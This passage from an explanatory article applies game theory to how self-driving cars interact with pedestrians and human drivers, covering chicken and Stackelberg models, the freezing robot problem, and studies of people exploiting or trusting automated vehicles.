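# Self-driving cars among other road users: cooperation, social dilemmas and exploitation

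## Why drivers and self-driving cars face social dilemmas

A self-driving car drives itself with no human expected to take over. On most streets it moves in mixed traffic, sharing the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and it regularly meets someone who wants to use the same piece of road at the same time. For example, a pedestrian and a car may reach a crossing together, a car on a slip road may need a driver in the main lane to open a gap, or two cars may arrive at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Under traffic law, one side has priority in many of these encounters, but in practice each side still watches the other and decides whether to give way.

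The car's half of that decision comes from its driving policy, the rule that turns what the car perceives into what it does next. Engineers may write this rule, or the car may learn it from data. Every car in a fleet may run the same policy, so people can learn what to expect from it. A pedestrian who has watched ten of the cars stop has good reason to expect the eleventh to stop too. Designers must therefore consider how the policy will perform once people have adapted to it.

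Game theory is the usual tool for that question. It describes an encounter as a game with a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. A car's payoff stands for the time, comfort and safety of the people inside it, since the car has no wishes of its own.

### Chicken, and two games that resemble it

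In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash, which is the worst result for both. A car and another road user face the same incentives when both want to go first at a crossing. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used a version of chicken in experiments on how people treat AI, and its payoffs serve as an example here. In each cell, the first number is the car's payoff and the second is the other road user's.

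| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| Car goes | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

These points were worth two cents each, so their amounts don't measure anything about real traffic. Only their order applies to the road. Going first while the other waits is best, both hesitating a little is second, waiting while the other goes is worse, and a clash is worst.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the other road user yields, the car's best response is to go (100 against 70). If the other road user goes, the car's best response is to yield (20 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. This game has two obvious equilibria: the car goes and the other yields, or the reverse. Mutual yielding gives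 each side 70, but it is not an equilibrium because either side could gain 30 by going instead.

The players can't tell from the payoffs which of the two equilibria to play, so they rely on priority signs and traffic lights. If a light gives each side the road half the time, each gets an average payoff of 60, and neither gains by disobeying as long as the other obeys.

Without such a cue, the players may use a mixed strategy, choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the other side yields with probability q, going gives the car 100q points on average, and yielding gives it 70q + 20(1 − q), or 20 + 50q. The two are equal when q = 0.4. The game is symmetric, so in the mixed equilibrium each side yields with probability 0.4 and goes with probability 0.6. Both go in 36% of encounters, and each side averages 40 points, compared with the 70 each would get if both yielded. This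 gap makes the encounter a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Karpus and colleagues used, each player again gets 70 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector again gets 100, but a lone cooperator gets 0 and mutual defection gives each player 30. Defecting is now the best response whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Two drivers at a jammed junction can face the same dilemma. Each does better by pushing in whether or not the other holds back, but when both push in, nobody moves. With many drivers, the same logic works more slowly, through refusals to give way that are each minor for the driver. Ophelia Deroy, the experiments' senior author, warned in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that if nobody lets self-driving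 cars in from side roads, the cars will form traffic jams of their own there.

Other road scenes involve less conflict, or a different kind. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark for AI driving agents, treats a standoff over who yields as a game of chicken, but a contested merge as a coordination game, in which players earn more when they settle on the same course of action. The merging car and the car in the lane both do well if both act on "merge ahead" or both act on "merge behind". However, the merging car's software lacks information about whether the other driver is inclined to make room. The benchmark also includes a pedestrian who either crosses or lurches towards the road and stops short. This is a signalling game, in which one player's movement conveys information that may be false, and the other player has to interpret it.

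### What commitment does

In the games so far, both players choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, responds. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) write the follower's best response to a leader's policy π_A as M(π_A) in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*. The leader chooses the policy that maximises its own expected payoff given that response, V_A(π_A, M(π_A)).

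A driving policy that people have come to know is a commitment of this kind. If everyone knows that the car always yields, the other road user does best by always going, which gets them 100 instead of 70 and leaves the car with 20 every time. If everyone knows that the car never yields, the other road user does best by yielding, and the car gets 100.

When drivers can commit to a move in advance, the advantage goes to whoever can make the more aggressive commitment, fair or not. Cooper and colleagues show this with a one-lane bridge, where the car that starts closer has the right of way. In their version of the game, the Stackelberg equilibrium is for the self-driving car to take the bridge first every time, even when the human driver is closer. By contrast, a self-driving car hard-coded to be cautious will back off the bridge to avoid a collision, so a human driver without the right of way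 can force it to retreat, a tactic they call bullying.

People outside cars can also move first. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) recounts an analysis of Norwegian zebra crossings in which the cyclist is the first mover, or Stackelberg leader. Once the cyclist has ridden out, the driver's best response is to yield.

Between always yielding and never yielding lies a range of policies that yield nearly always. A real collision is also far worse than 0 points. Set the payoff for a crash at −1,000 for both sides, leave the rest of the table alone, and suppose the car refuses to yield with probability p. The other road user's average payoffs are:

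- from going: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- from yielding: 70(1 − p) + 20p = 70 − 50p

The two options are equally good for the other road user when p = 30/1,050, or about 2.9%. Above that, yielding is better. If a car refuses to yield slightly more often than one time in 35, and the other road user knows this and acts in their own interest, the car averages about 71 points, compared with 20 for a car that always yields. The other road user averages about 69 instead of 100.

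Michieli and Badia reach a similar figure from different payoffs. In their model, a cyclist who rides across loses 500 in a collision and gains 20 if the car stops. In the mixed equilibrium with a human driver, the driver keeps going about 2.7% of the time and the cyclist yields in about 94% of encounters. When the car drives itself, it always stops and the cyclist always rides. The 2.7% is close to the earlier 2.9% partly by luck, since both depend on the payoffs chosen for the model. More generally, a small chance of a very bad crash outweighs saving a few seconds.

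The required probability of refusal depends on how much a clash harms the other road user. If they lose C points in a clash, the threshold in this example is 30/(C + 50). If C is a million, three refusals in 100,000 are enough. If C is 100, which might stand for a fright or a loud horn, the car has to refuse 20% of the time. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, make this trade-off between frequency and severity central to their proposal for self-driving cars. They suggest replacing rare collisions with frequent mild discomfort, such as a vehicle that comes uncomfortably close.

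The other person also has to believe that the car will carry out the threat. If a car does not stop one time in 35, a pedestrian will usually see it stop many times first, and may conclude that it always stops. Calculations of best responses assume that pedestrians know the car's policy, which people on a pavement do not.

Designers have reason to hesitate over a car that threatens to hit people who don't give way. The car would seldom hit anyone if everybody understood the threat and gave way, but a child may not understand it, and an adult may be looking at a phone. Even if both players follow the mixed equilibrium exactly, both will go once in 1,225 encounters, which for a car with a hundred contested encounters a day means a crash about every twelve days. Camara and Fox note that a death resulting from a deliberate programming decision might count as premeditated, and so as murder rather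 than manslaughter. According to an article in The Conversation, it is hard to see how cars that occasionally run into people on purpose could be legally or morally acceptable. Human drivers avoid the problem of intent because the threat they pose comes from inattention, drink and bad temper rather than from a design decision.

### Crosswalk chicken

The urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball bases an argument about the future of cities on how pedestrians would respond to self-driving cars (*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, 2018). In a summary of the article, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he writes that pedestrians today give way to cars even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and most won't accept the risk that the driver is drunk or distracted. A good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath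 who prefers death to losing, which a self-driving car cannot do. Because its software also obeys the law and is never drunk or distracted, pedestrians can cross in front of it with impunity.

The argument assumes that manufacturers make their cars risk-averse, that the cars follow the rules of the road, and that pedestrians know this. Millard-Ball told Maclean's for *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* that liability gives manufacturers huge incentives to make their cars risk-averse. He also states explicitly that sight distances and speeds must leave the car enough braking distance. Where they do not, stepping out remains as dangerous as before, however the car is programmed.

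From these premises Millard-Ball sketches three futures, which Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes. In the first, pedestrian supremacy, people cross wherever they like, cars drop their passengers at the edge of the centre, and walking becomes the quick way to get around. In the second, a regulatory response, cities put up fences between pavement and road, enforce jaywalking laws, and shift liability for collisions to the pedestrian who broke the rules. In the third, people keep driving themselves because a self-driving car is too slow in town. In a passage that Maclean's quotes, Millard-Ball writes that a human driver keeps "the credible threat" of hitting a jaywalker. The third future would undercut the first, since streets built around pedestrians make sense only if most vehicles drive themselves.

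He said in The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) that some people will still let the cars through, and that self-driving cars will remain viable in cities but will be slower. He also said that asserting one's right of way becomes worthwhile once there are enough self-driving cars on the street.

Suppose a pedestrian cannot tell the two kinds of car apart, self-driving cars always yield, and human drivers fail to yield one time in ten. Under the payoffs above, with a crash at −1,000, crossing becomes the pedestrian's better choice only when the overall rate of failing to yield drops below 2.9%, which happens when about seven cars in ten drive themselves. Until then, human drivers protect self-driving cars from exploitation. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports one of Millard-Ball's own qualifications,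 that people who do not know who or what is driving may wait until they are sure the car has seen them. Michieli and Badia instead assume that a cyclist can recognise a self-driving car because it will probably look different. If they are right, self-driving cars lose this protection early. But a pedestrian who recognises the car may still doubt its sensors, and a suspected 3% chance of not being seen would deter them as much as a car programmed to refuse to yield 3% of the time.

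Another objection is that drivers may yield out of courtesy. A driver scores 30 points more by going past a yielding car than by yielding to it, so guilt that outweighs 30 points is enough to stop the driver from going. But it is unclear how much guilt drivers would feel toward a machine. Karpus and colleagues suggest that courtesy in traffic may depend on guilt and on angry looks from other drivers, which a self-driving car cannot give.

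Habit may also slow the change. According to Scientific American, city residents learn when local drivers will yield and cross accordingly, as people do in Rome, while tourists there hesitate and dash. The magazine expects these local customs to become irrelevant once all the cars obey the law, but they seem likely to last longer than that. Someone who has waited at kerbs for forty years will not stop waiting on the day the fleet changes, though habits that people learned from how cars behave can presumably shift when the cars behave differently.

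The law could change the payoffs directly. Michieli and Badia model this with a fine of 15 points for a cyclist who rides or walks across in front of the car. In the revised game, the only equilibrium is that the cyclist yields and the car goes. This result also depends on their raising the payoff for a cyclist who yields when the car stops too, from 3 points to 15. If they had left it at 3, the cyclist would still have ridden across whenever the car was sure to stop, because doing so was worth 5 points even after the fine. They also assume that the cyclist is always fined, but no city enforces its laws that consistently.

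Millard-Ball's argument therefore establishes that an incentive exists. Experiments and street data are needed to show whether, and how often, people act on it, and he had none of his own.

### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists had already seen robots stop making progress among people, and had traced this to a different cause. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem in a crowded room. The robot's planner predicts where each person will walk as if their movements were independent of the robot and of everyone else. Without new observations, each prediction becomes more uncertain the further ahead it extends. Soon the regions where people might be cover all the floor ahead, so the planner rates every path as unsafe and the robot stops or swerves wildly.

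Trautman shows that better prediction is not enough, because a robot's planner can fail in ordinary situations even when it knows each person's path perfectly. When people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, so it goes all the way around them, even though they would have been willing to let it through. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way. People get through crowds because each of them adjusts a little and expects the others to do the same.

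Trautman addressed this by building that mutual adjustment into the robot's predictions. The planner was tested over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy hours, with crowds of about one person per square metre. Its most complete version performed about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control, while a planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

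Writers on self-driving cars now use the term "freezing robot problem" more broadly, for any cautious robot that stops making progress because it yields to everyone. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes a vehicle that freezes because pedestrians learn that they can push in front of it. The paper tests a remedy based on Sequential Chicken, a model in which the two sides choose repeatedly between yielding and going as they approach each other, rather than just once. Trautman's robot also froze, but a remedy for one case may fail in the other. His robot needed to expect that people would make room, but if people have learned that a car always stops, a car that expects them to make room will keep predicting gaps that do not open.

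### Why the car is standing still

A self-driving car can end up stopped with a person in front of it in three situations, which differ in what the person gains.

A failure to coordinate benefits nobody. For example, a car and a pedestrian may both wait, or both start and then brake, when either order of crossing would have been better for both. Trautman's dining hall is another example. Clearer signals, better prediction and simple priority rules can help, because the two sides' goals are compatible.

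In opportunistic exploitation, someone gains at the car's expense by relying on its tendency to yield. A driver crosses the bridge out of turn, or a pedestrian steps out because the car will stop. The person wants to save a few seconds and has nothing against the car, so the behaviour should stop if something removes the gain, such as a credible chance that the car will not yield, a fine, or enough guilt.

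Camara and Fox mention people who intentionally block a vehicle's path. These saboteurs aim to stop the car and may give up time to do it. The calculation that led to 2.9% barely applies to them, because it is based on someone who wants to cross the road. A car that pressed forward might endanger them without persuading them to move.

Some cases fall between these descriptions. When Soni and Fox tested their vehicle with 27 pedestrians, the safety operator on board had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator's reactions, and that they would have behaved less aggressively with no operator there. Like exploiters, they relied on the vehicle stopping, but they did so out of curiosity.

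## Measuring whether people take advantage of self-driving cars

Drivers cut in front of one another every day, so a driver who cuts in front of a self-driving car may be treating it no worse than anyone else. Researchers therefore compare how people treat self-driving cars and human drivers in the same situation. If they find a difference, they still have to explain it. A driver may leave a self-driving car less room out of selfishness, curiosity or impatience, or because the driver has good reason to believe it will brake in time.

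### What people say they would do

The cheapest method is a survey. For *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (2020), Liu, Du and colleagues gave 998 drivers in China and South Korea an eleven-item questionnaire about bullying other vehicles. Respondents reported a stronger intention to bully machine drivers than human ones. Men and younger drivers reported more aggressive intentions than women and older drivers, and Chinese drivers more than Korean ones. Attitudes toward self-driving cars correlated only weakly with the intention to bully. The scores were low overall, as Paschalidis and Chen point out in *Moral disengagement mechanisms in interactions of human drivers with autonomous vehicles* (2022), so most respondents said they were unlikely to bully either kind of driver.

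People may also excuse aggression more readily when the victim is a machine. For *Is it OK to bully automated cars?* (2022), Liu, Zhai and Li showed 956 people a video of a car repeatedly braking in front of either a self-driving car or a human driver. Participants who were asked about the front car's behaviour towards "this" self-driving car or human driver found it more acceptable, less risky and less immoral when the victim was the self-driving car. Those who were asked about the behaviour with no mention of the victim judged it the same in both cases. Liu, Zhai and Li suggest that self-driving cars might need to blend in with ordinary ones. However, the video shows harassment rather than exploitation, because the driver gains nothing by braking, and viewers who excuse this behaviour may never do it themselves.

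Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, measured something closer to a driving decision. They showed 36 American drivers recordings from a driving simulator and paused each one just before the other vehicle reacted. In one scene, the viewer wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that is about seven seconds away. Overall, drivers were not reliably more likely to choose the aggressive move when the other car drove itself. Among the 12 whom a questionnaire had classed as aggressive drivers, the odds of choosing it were 2.6 times as high with a self-driving car. That result is tentative, because the three groups of drivers did not differ significantly in how they reacted to self-driving cars. Some of the apparent exploitation may also be impatience, because before making these choices the drivers had watched the self-driving car wait three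 seconds at a green light and stop at a yellow one, and the aggressive drivers had felt anxious and uncomfortable behind it.

### Games with money at stake

Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments in which nearly 2,000 participants each played one game, once, against an anonymous human or an AI agent. Participants knew which they were facing and were paid according to their choices. In the main experiments, the AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

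The clearest result came from the Trust game. The first player can end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. When making this choice, the second player knows that the first has already taken the risk, much like a driver who sees that a self-driving car has already braked.

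Seventy-five percent of the second players who faced a human chose the equal split, compared with 34% of those who faced an AI. Both groups had the same temptation of 30 points, or 60 cents.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
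| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Participants expected about the same from an AI as from a human, as the last two columns show, so distrust does not seem to explain why they cooperated less with machines. Chicken players who expected their partner to yield were readier to take advantage of an AI, with 73% yielding to a human and 57% to an AI.

The stag hunt rules out another explanation, that people like to beat machines. In this game, two cooperators get 100 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets only 50 but leaves the other with nothing, so beating the partner means earning less. Few people defected, and the small difference between human and AI partners was not statistically significant.

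In the last experiment, the participant passed the move to a partner, who could take a safe payoff or pass the move back. The partner passed it back, which was a favour because it could not earn the partner anything extra. The participant then either split four stars worth money equally or kept them all. Of the participants with a human partner, 43% split the stars, compared with 22% of those with an AI partner. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI.

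The evidence is weaker in chicken, the game closest to a contested crossing. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which is reasonable because they had predicted the direction of the difference. In a two-sided test, though, the chicken and prisoner's dilemma results would both just miss the usual 5% threshold. When they repeated chicken with AI agents described differently, more people cooperated, which they attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. The Trust result was replicated. If the same pattern holds on the road, people will take more advantage of a car that has already stopped for them than of one that is still approaching.

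A game also leaves out the danger of a collision and, usually, the passenger. No particular person benefited from the AI's points, whereas a self-driving taxi may be carrying someone who is late for work.

### Japan and the United States

Those results came from the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with translated instructions and similar stakes. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, they compared these players' choices with those of the earlier American players. In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players repaid a human and 56% repaid an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI.

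Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner also reported less guilt if the partner was an AI (an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6) than if it was human (1.5). Japanese players felt about as guilty for exploiting an AI, with an average of 2.5, as for exploiting a human.

The researchers asked about feelings after the game and compared only players who had exploited their partner. The comparison leaves out anyone whom guilt had stopped, so it doesn't show that guilt protects machines in Japan. The researchers describe the link as a correlation, and suggest that Japanese players may instead care more about their reputation or think more about a human behind the machine.

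They also write that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan, but their data don't establish this. Across the two games, 69% of the relevant Japanese players cooperated with humans and 61% with AI agents. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. There is better evidence that Japanese players exploit AI less than Americans do, although it comes mostly from the Trust game. A designer could reasonably expect the problem to vary between countries, but should not assume that any country is free of it.

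### Staged encounters on the road

In 2020, a team from Delft ran an experiment on a quiet road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, reported in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022). A professional driver drove a Toyota Prius past 18 men at a steady 40 km/h. On some runs, the car had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel. Each participant sat in his own car beside the road and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of the Prius. The time between the cars at that moment is his critical gap, the shortest he would accept.

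The men accepted significantly shorter gaps in front of the supposedly self-driving car. Because the same person drove the car at the same speed in both disguises, the difference must come from what the men believed about it. Nine of them then read that the car avoided risks and could accurately predict what others would do, and their average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. Eight others read that it might fail to detect its surroundings, and their gaps hardly changed.

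However, lowering a hand carries no risk, and nobody pulled out. When the men did drive, they moved back in closer to the "self-driving" car after overtaking it than they did with the ordinary car. As a group, they followed both cars at about the same distance, although half left more room behind the "self-driving" car and half left less.

Simulator studies also suggest that drivers accept shorter gaps around self-driving cars, though not in every case. In an experiment by the British laboratory TRL (2017), described by Paschalidis and Chen, drivers accepted smaller gaps when more of the traffic was self-driving. Some said this was because a self-driving car would react faster and avoid a crash. Trende and colleagues (2019) found the effect among 17 drivers in Germany who were under time pressure, but according to Ma and Zhang, there was no significant effect without time pressure. *Behavioral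 adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* reports that more than 90% of participants changed their behaviour around self-driving cars, but in such different ways that the size of the overall effect remained unclear.

Several other studies measure how closely people follow a self-driving car. Soni and colleagues list field tests by Rahmati and colleagues (2019) and Mahdinia and colleagues (2021), each with nine American drivers, who left less room behind the automated car. Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested ten drivers in China. Those who believed in the technology followed the automated car more closely, sceptics kept a greater distance, and neutral drivers followed it as they would any other car. Wen and colleagues (2022) found in street recordings that drivers left shorter time gaps behind Waymo's cars. These studies are better evidence of trust than of exploitation,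 because a driver who follows closely relies on the car not to brake suddenly and gains nothing from its readiness to yield.

### Pedestrians and the missing driver

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat to see what pedestrians would do when a car seemed to have no driver. The car had a fake laser sensor on its roof and "Stanford Autonomous Car" on its doors, and it met 67 pedestrians and cyclists on the Stanford campus. Of the 30 people who agreed to an interview, 26 believed that the car was driving itself. Nearly everyone crossed in front of it, seemingly as they normally would. Two people walked around it, both on a day when the driver was deliberately stopping late and then creeping forward.

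The study had no ordinary car for comparison, so it could not detect a modest increase in boldness. It does show that people can cross without eye contact or a wave from a driver. Li, Currano and colleagues repeated the method with 130 pedestrians in the Netherlands (*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*) and concluded that people do change their behaviour in front of a self-driving car, though this could mean more caution or less.

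Other researchers have found no change. Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, describe a study by Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) in which pedestrians expected self-driving cars always to stop for them. Despite this expectation, the researchers saw no discernible difference on real streets between how people behaved towards self-driving and human-driven vehicles.

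Some people test the cars on purpose. Paschalidis and Chen cite a video analysis in which Madigan and colleagues (2019) found about one such incident every five hours. They also describe a disguised-driver trial in which Moore and colleagues (2020) saw a few pedestrians and one driver test the vehicle. Moore and colleagues thought curiosity was an important reason, and the pedestrians who tested Soni and Fox's safety operator gave a similar explanation. One incident every five hours would be a minor nuisance for a single car, but a fleet of a thousand cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, would have 2,000 incidents a day.

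Evidence from overhead cameras in Washington, D.C., is harder to interpret. In *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, Elayan and Kontar (2025) analysed 28 tracks of automated vehicles turning left at four junctions. Per vehicle, the automated cars had more encounters than other cars in which they and a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider crossed nearly the same spot within five seconds of each other. This measure does not show whether people were pushing in front of the cars or the cars were turning close behind them. The researchers also found 23 cases in which a pedestrian slowed down and then sped up again near a turning car, nine of them involving an automated car. Those nine pedestrians seem to have been unsure of the car rather than confident that it would give way.

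### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

The largest comparison of how drivers cut in front of self-driving and human-driven cars on real streets is *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, May 2026). It used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars that also track the surrounding vehicles. The study searched 25,906 scenes for cut-ins, where a driver changes lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. It found 706 in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles within 75 metres of the Waymo car.

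| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap at entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at entry, speeds matched | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.90 km/h | 3.83 km/h |
| Median smallest distance during the lane change | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |

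The gap at entry is the distance from the rear of the car cutting in to the front of the vehicle behind it. It was about two metres shorter in front of the Waymo car, a difference far too consistent to be chance. The difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. But the two groups overlap heavily. If one cut-in of each kind were chosen at random, the one in front of the Waymo car would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time.

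The very shortest gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo car, although they should also have been more common if drivers were boldly exploiting it. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's reliable braking prevents such gaps from lasting, but the gaps are measured at the moment of entry, when the car has had little time to react.

The speeds matter more. Alhuraish and colleagues calculate the speed difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the vehicle behind, so a positive number means that the car in front is pulling away. Yet they take the larger difference as a sign that drivers close in on the Waymo car and expect it to make room. In 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, they could not calculate a time to collision, as happens when the gap is not shrinking. At the median speeds, a gap of 7.58 metres would grow to about 9.5 metres within a second.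 In the event that they replay as a typical example, the driver brakes after merging and the time to collision falls to 1.1 seconds, so it belongs to the other 8.6%.

The reported distances also conflict. The smallest distance during a lane change cannot be larger than the distance at any moment of it, including entry, yet the median smallest distance is 12.10 metres and the median gap at entry is 7.58 metres. At least one of these must not have been measured as defined. If the smallest distances are correct, the difference between the two groups is 1.1 metres rather than two.

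The Waymo car's own driving may produce part of the effect. It leaves a large space ahead, so almost any driver in the next lane can move in. A human driver who follows closely leaves no room, so the cut-ins that would have been tightest never happen. The cut-ins that do happen in front of human drivers may come disproportionately from moments when the driver has hung back or made room on purpose. Matching speeds does not correct for this. Counting cut-ins does not either, because each scene contains one Waymo car and many other vehicles. To know what gaps drivers will accept, a researcher also needs data on the gaps they rejected, which this comparison lacks.

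### Exploitation or a correct judgement of safety

Even if the two metres are real, they have two possible explanations, according to Alhuraish and colleagues. One is deliberate exploitation. The driver knows that the Waymo car will not speed up to close the gap, and takes a space they would leave alone in front of a human driver. The other is what the researchers call implicit recalibration. The driver has noticed, perhaps without thinking about it, that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, and now needs less room to feel safe.

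Recalibration can be correct. A gap in front of a human driver has to allow for the chance that the driver is looking at a phone. If a self-driving car is always watching the road, a gap of eight metres in front of it may be as safe as a gap of ten metres in front of a human driver. TRL's participants reasoned this way, and the Dutch drivers who accepted shorter gaps after reading about the car's abilities apparently did too.

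The same driver can do both, by correctly judging that the car will brake and cutting in for that reason. It therefore helps to ask whether the driver gained by making the car slow down. A driver who forces it to brake in order to save a few seconds has taken advantage of it, but one who moves into a space without slowing it has not, however short the gap.

By that standard, the Waymo cars in the recordings lost little, if anything, from cut-ins. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the median Waymo car slowed by 2.42 km/h and the median human-driven vehicle by 1.42 km/h. A passenger would hardly notice the extra 1 km/h, and the car may have been restoring its usual following distance rather than avoiding danger. A hundred such cut-ins on one journey would matter more, but the study does not establish whether they happen more often to a Waymo car than to a human driver on the same road.

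Alhuraish and colleagues argue that engineers face the same problem whether drivers are exploiting the car or have correctly judged how it brakes, since the car has to handle more cut-ins at short range. That is true for braking, but the remedies differ. Making the car less predictable might discourage exploiters, but for drivers who have judged its braking correctly, it would remove the reliability that makes their shorter gaps safe.

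### A study that could separate the explanations

Soni and colleagues varied the car's appearance but not its driving. A stronger experiment would vary both on a busy merge. Half the runs would use a car that looks self-driving, and half would use the same model without markings. In each half, the car would sometimes leave the long gaps typical of a Waymo car and sometimes drive like an average commuter. If drivers cut in more closely whenever the car leaves long gaps, whatever it looks like, they are responding to the space in front of them. If they do so only when the car looks self-driving, they are acting on their beliefs about machines.

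Two further comparisons would help show which beliefs are involved. One is a car with a visible human driver and a large sign saying that it brakes automatically. Drivers who have learned to expect automatic braking should cut in on it as closely as on a self-driving car, while drivers who are considerate to people but not to machines should leave it more room. The other is a self-driving car that sometimes runs empty and sometimes carries visible passengers. It brakes equally well either way, but a cut-in delays somebody only when there are passengers. Drivers might also keep their distance from the occupied car because a crash with people on board would be worse, so interviewers should ask some of them how likely they thought the car was to brake, much as Karpus and colleagues asked players to predict their partner's choice.

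The cameras would have to record every driver who had a chance to cut in, including those who stayed in their lane, along with the space available, both speeds, and any braking and delay that followed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the Waymo recordings, the researchers would need about 310 cut-ins for each version of the car. They would also need to return to the same road over several months, because curiosity should fade as commuters get used to the cars, while exploitation should grow as they learn what they can get away with.

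## Modelling what other road users will do

To choose a move, a self-driving car needs to predict what everyone nearby will do. In the simplest method, the software extends each person's current speed and heading a few seconds ahead, treats the result as fixed, and plans a path around it. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) calls this strategy "predict then plan". It needs little computation, but it ignores how people will react to the car, and so leaves out the mutual adjustment that Trautman had to build into his dining-hall robot.

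Suppose a car on a slip road needs a 30-metre gap, and the vehicles in the main lane are travelling 20 metres apart at the same speed. The forecast assumes they will stay 20 metres apart, so the car waits at the end of the slip road. A human driver would edge towards the lane and expect someone to slow down. The forecast can also be dangerously wrong if it predicts a 35-metre gap but a driver closes it on seeing the car's indicator.

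Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, call this the one-way interaction assumption. They accept it for models of one car following another, but not for merging or negotiating a junction, where each driver influences the other. Several kinds of model are designed to represent this mutual influence.

### The other driver as a follower

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, treat the encounter as a Stackelberg game in which the car leads and the human driver gives a best response. Let x be the current state of the road, u_R the car's planned steering and acceleration, and u_H the driver's. R_R and R_H are the rewards of the car (the robot) and the human. The car solves two problems, one inside the other:

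- the driver's response: u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)
- the car's plan: the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The researchers learned R_H by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain recorded driving. With this model, the car merges ahead of a driver because it predicts that the driver will brake. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind. The car also learned to back up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first, although nobody had programmed that signal.

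*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) explicitly assumes that the car knows the driver's cost function and that the driver responds to the car without trying to influence it. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses the same leader–follower form to avoid an infinite regress, in which the car predicts the driver's prediction of the car's prediction, and so on.

The assumption that other road users don't try to influence the car fails when a driver speeds up to stop the car from merging. The assumption also rules out exploitation, because a person who exploits the car is reasoning about how it will respond. If a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, this model can explain the decision only by how much the pedestrian values their time, not by their expectation that the car will brake.

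A short planning horizon causes a separate problem. In an overtaking test in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a car that planned only a short way ahead accelerated, then braked and stayed behind the human driver. With a longer-horizon game-theoretic planner added above the short-term one, the car overtook, in one version by tailgating until the driver changed lanes. A good model of how people respond can therefore produce driving they would resent.

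### Equilibrium, levels and mistakes

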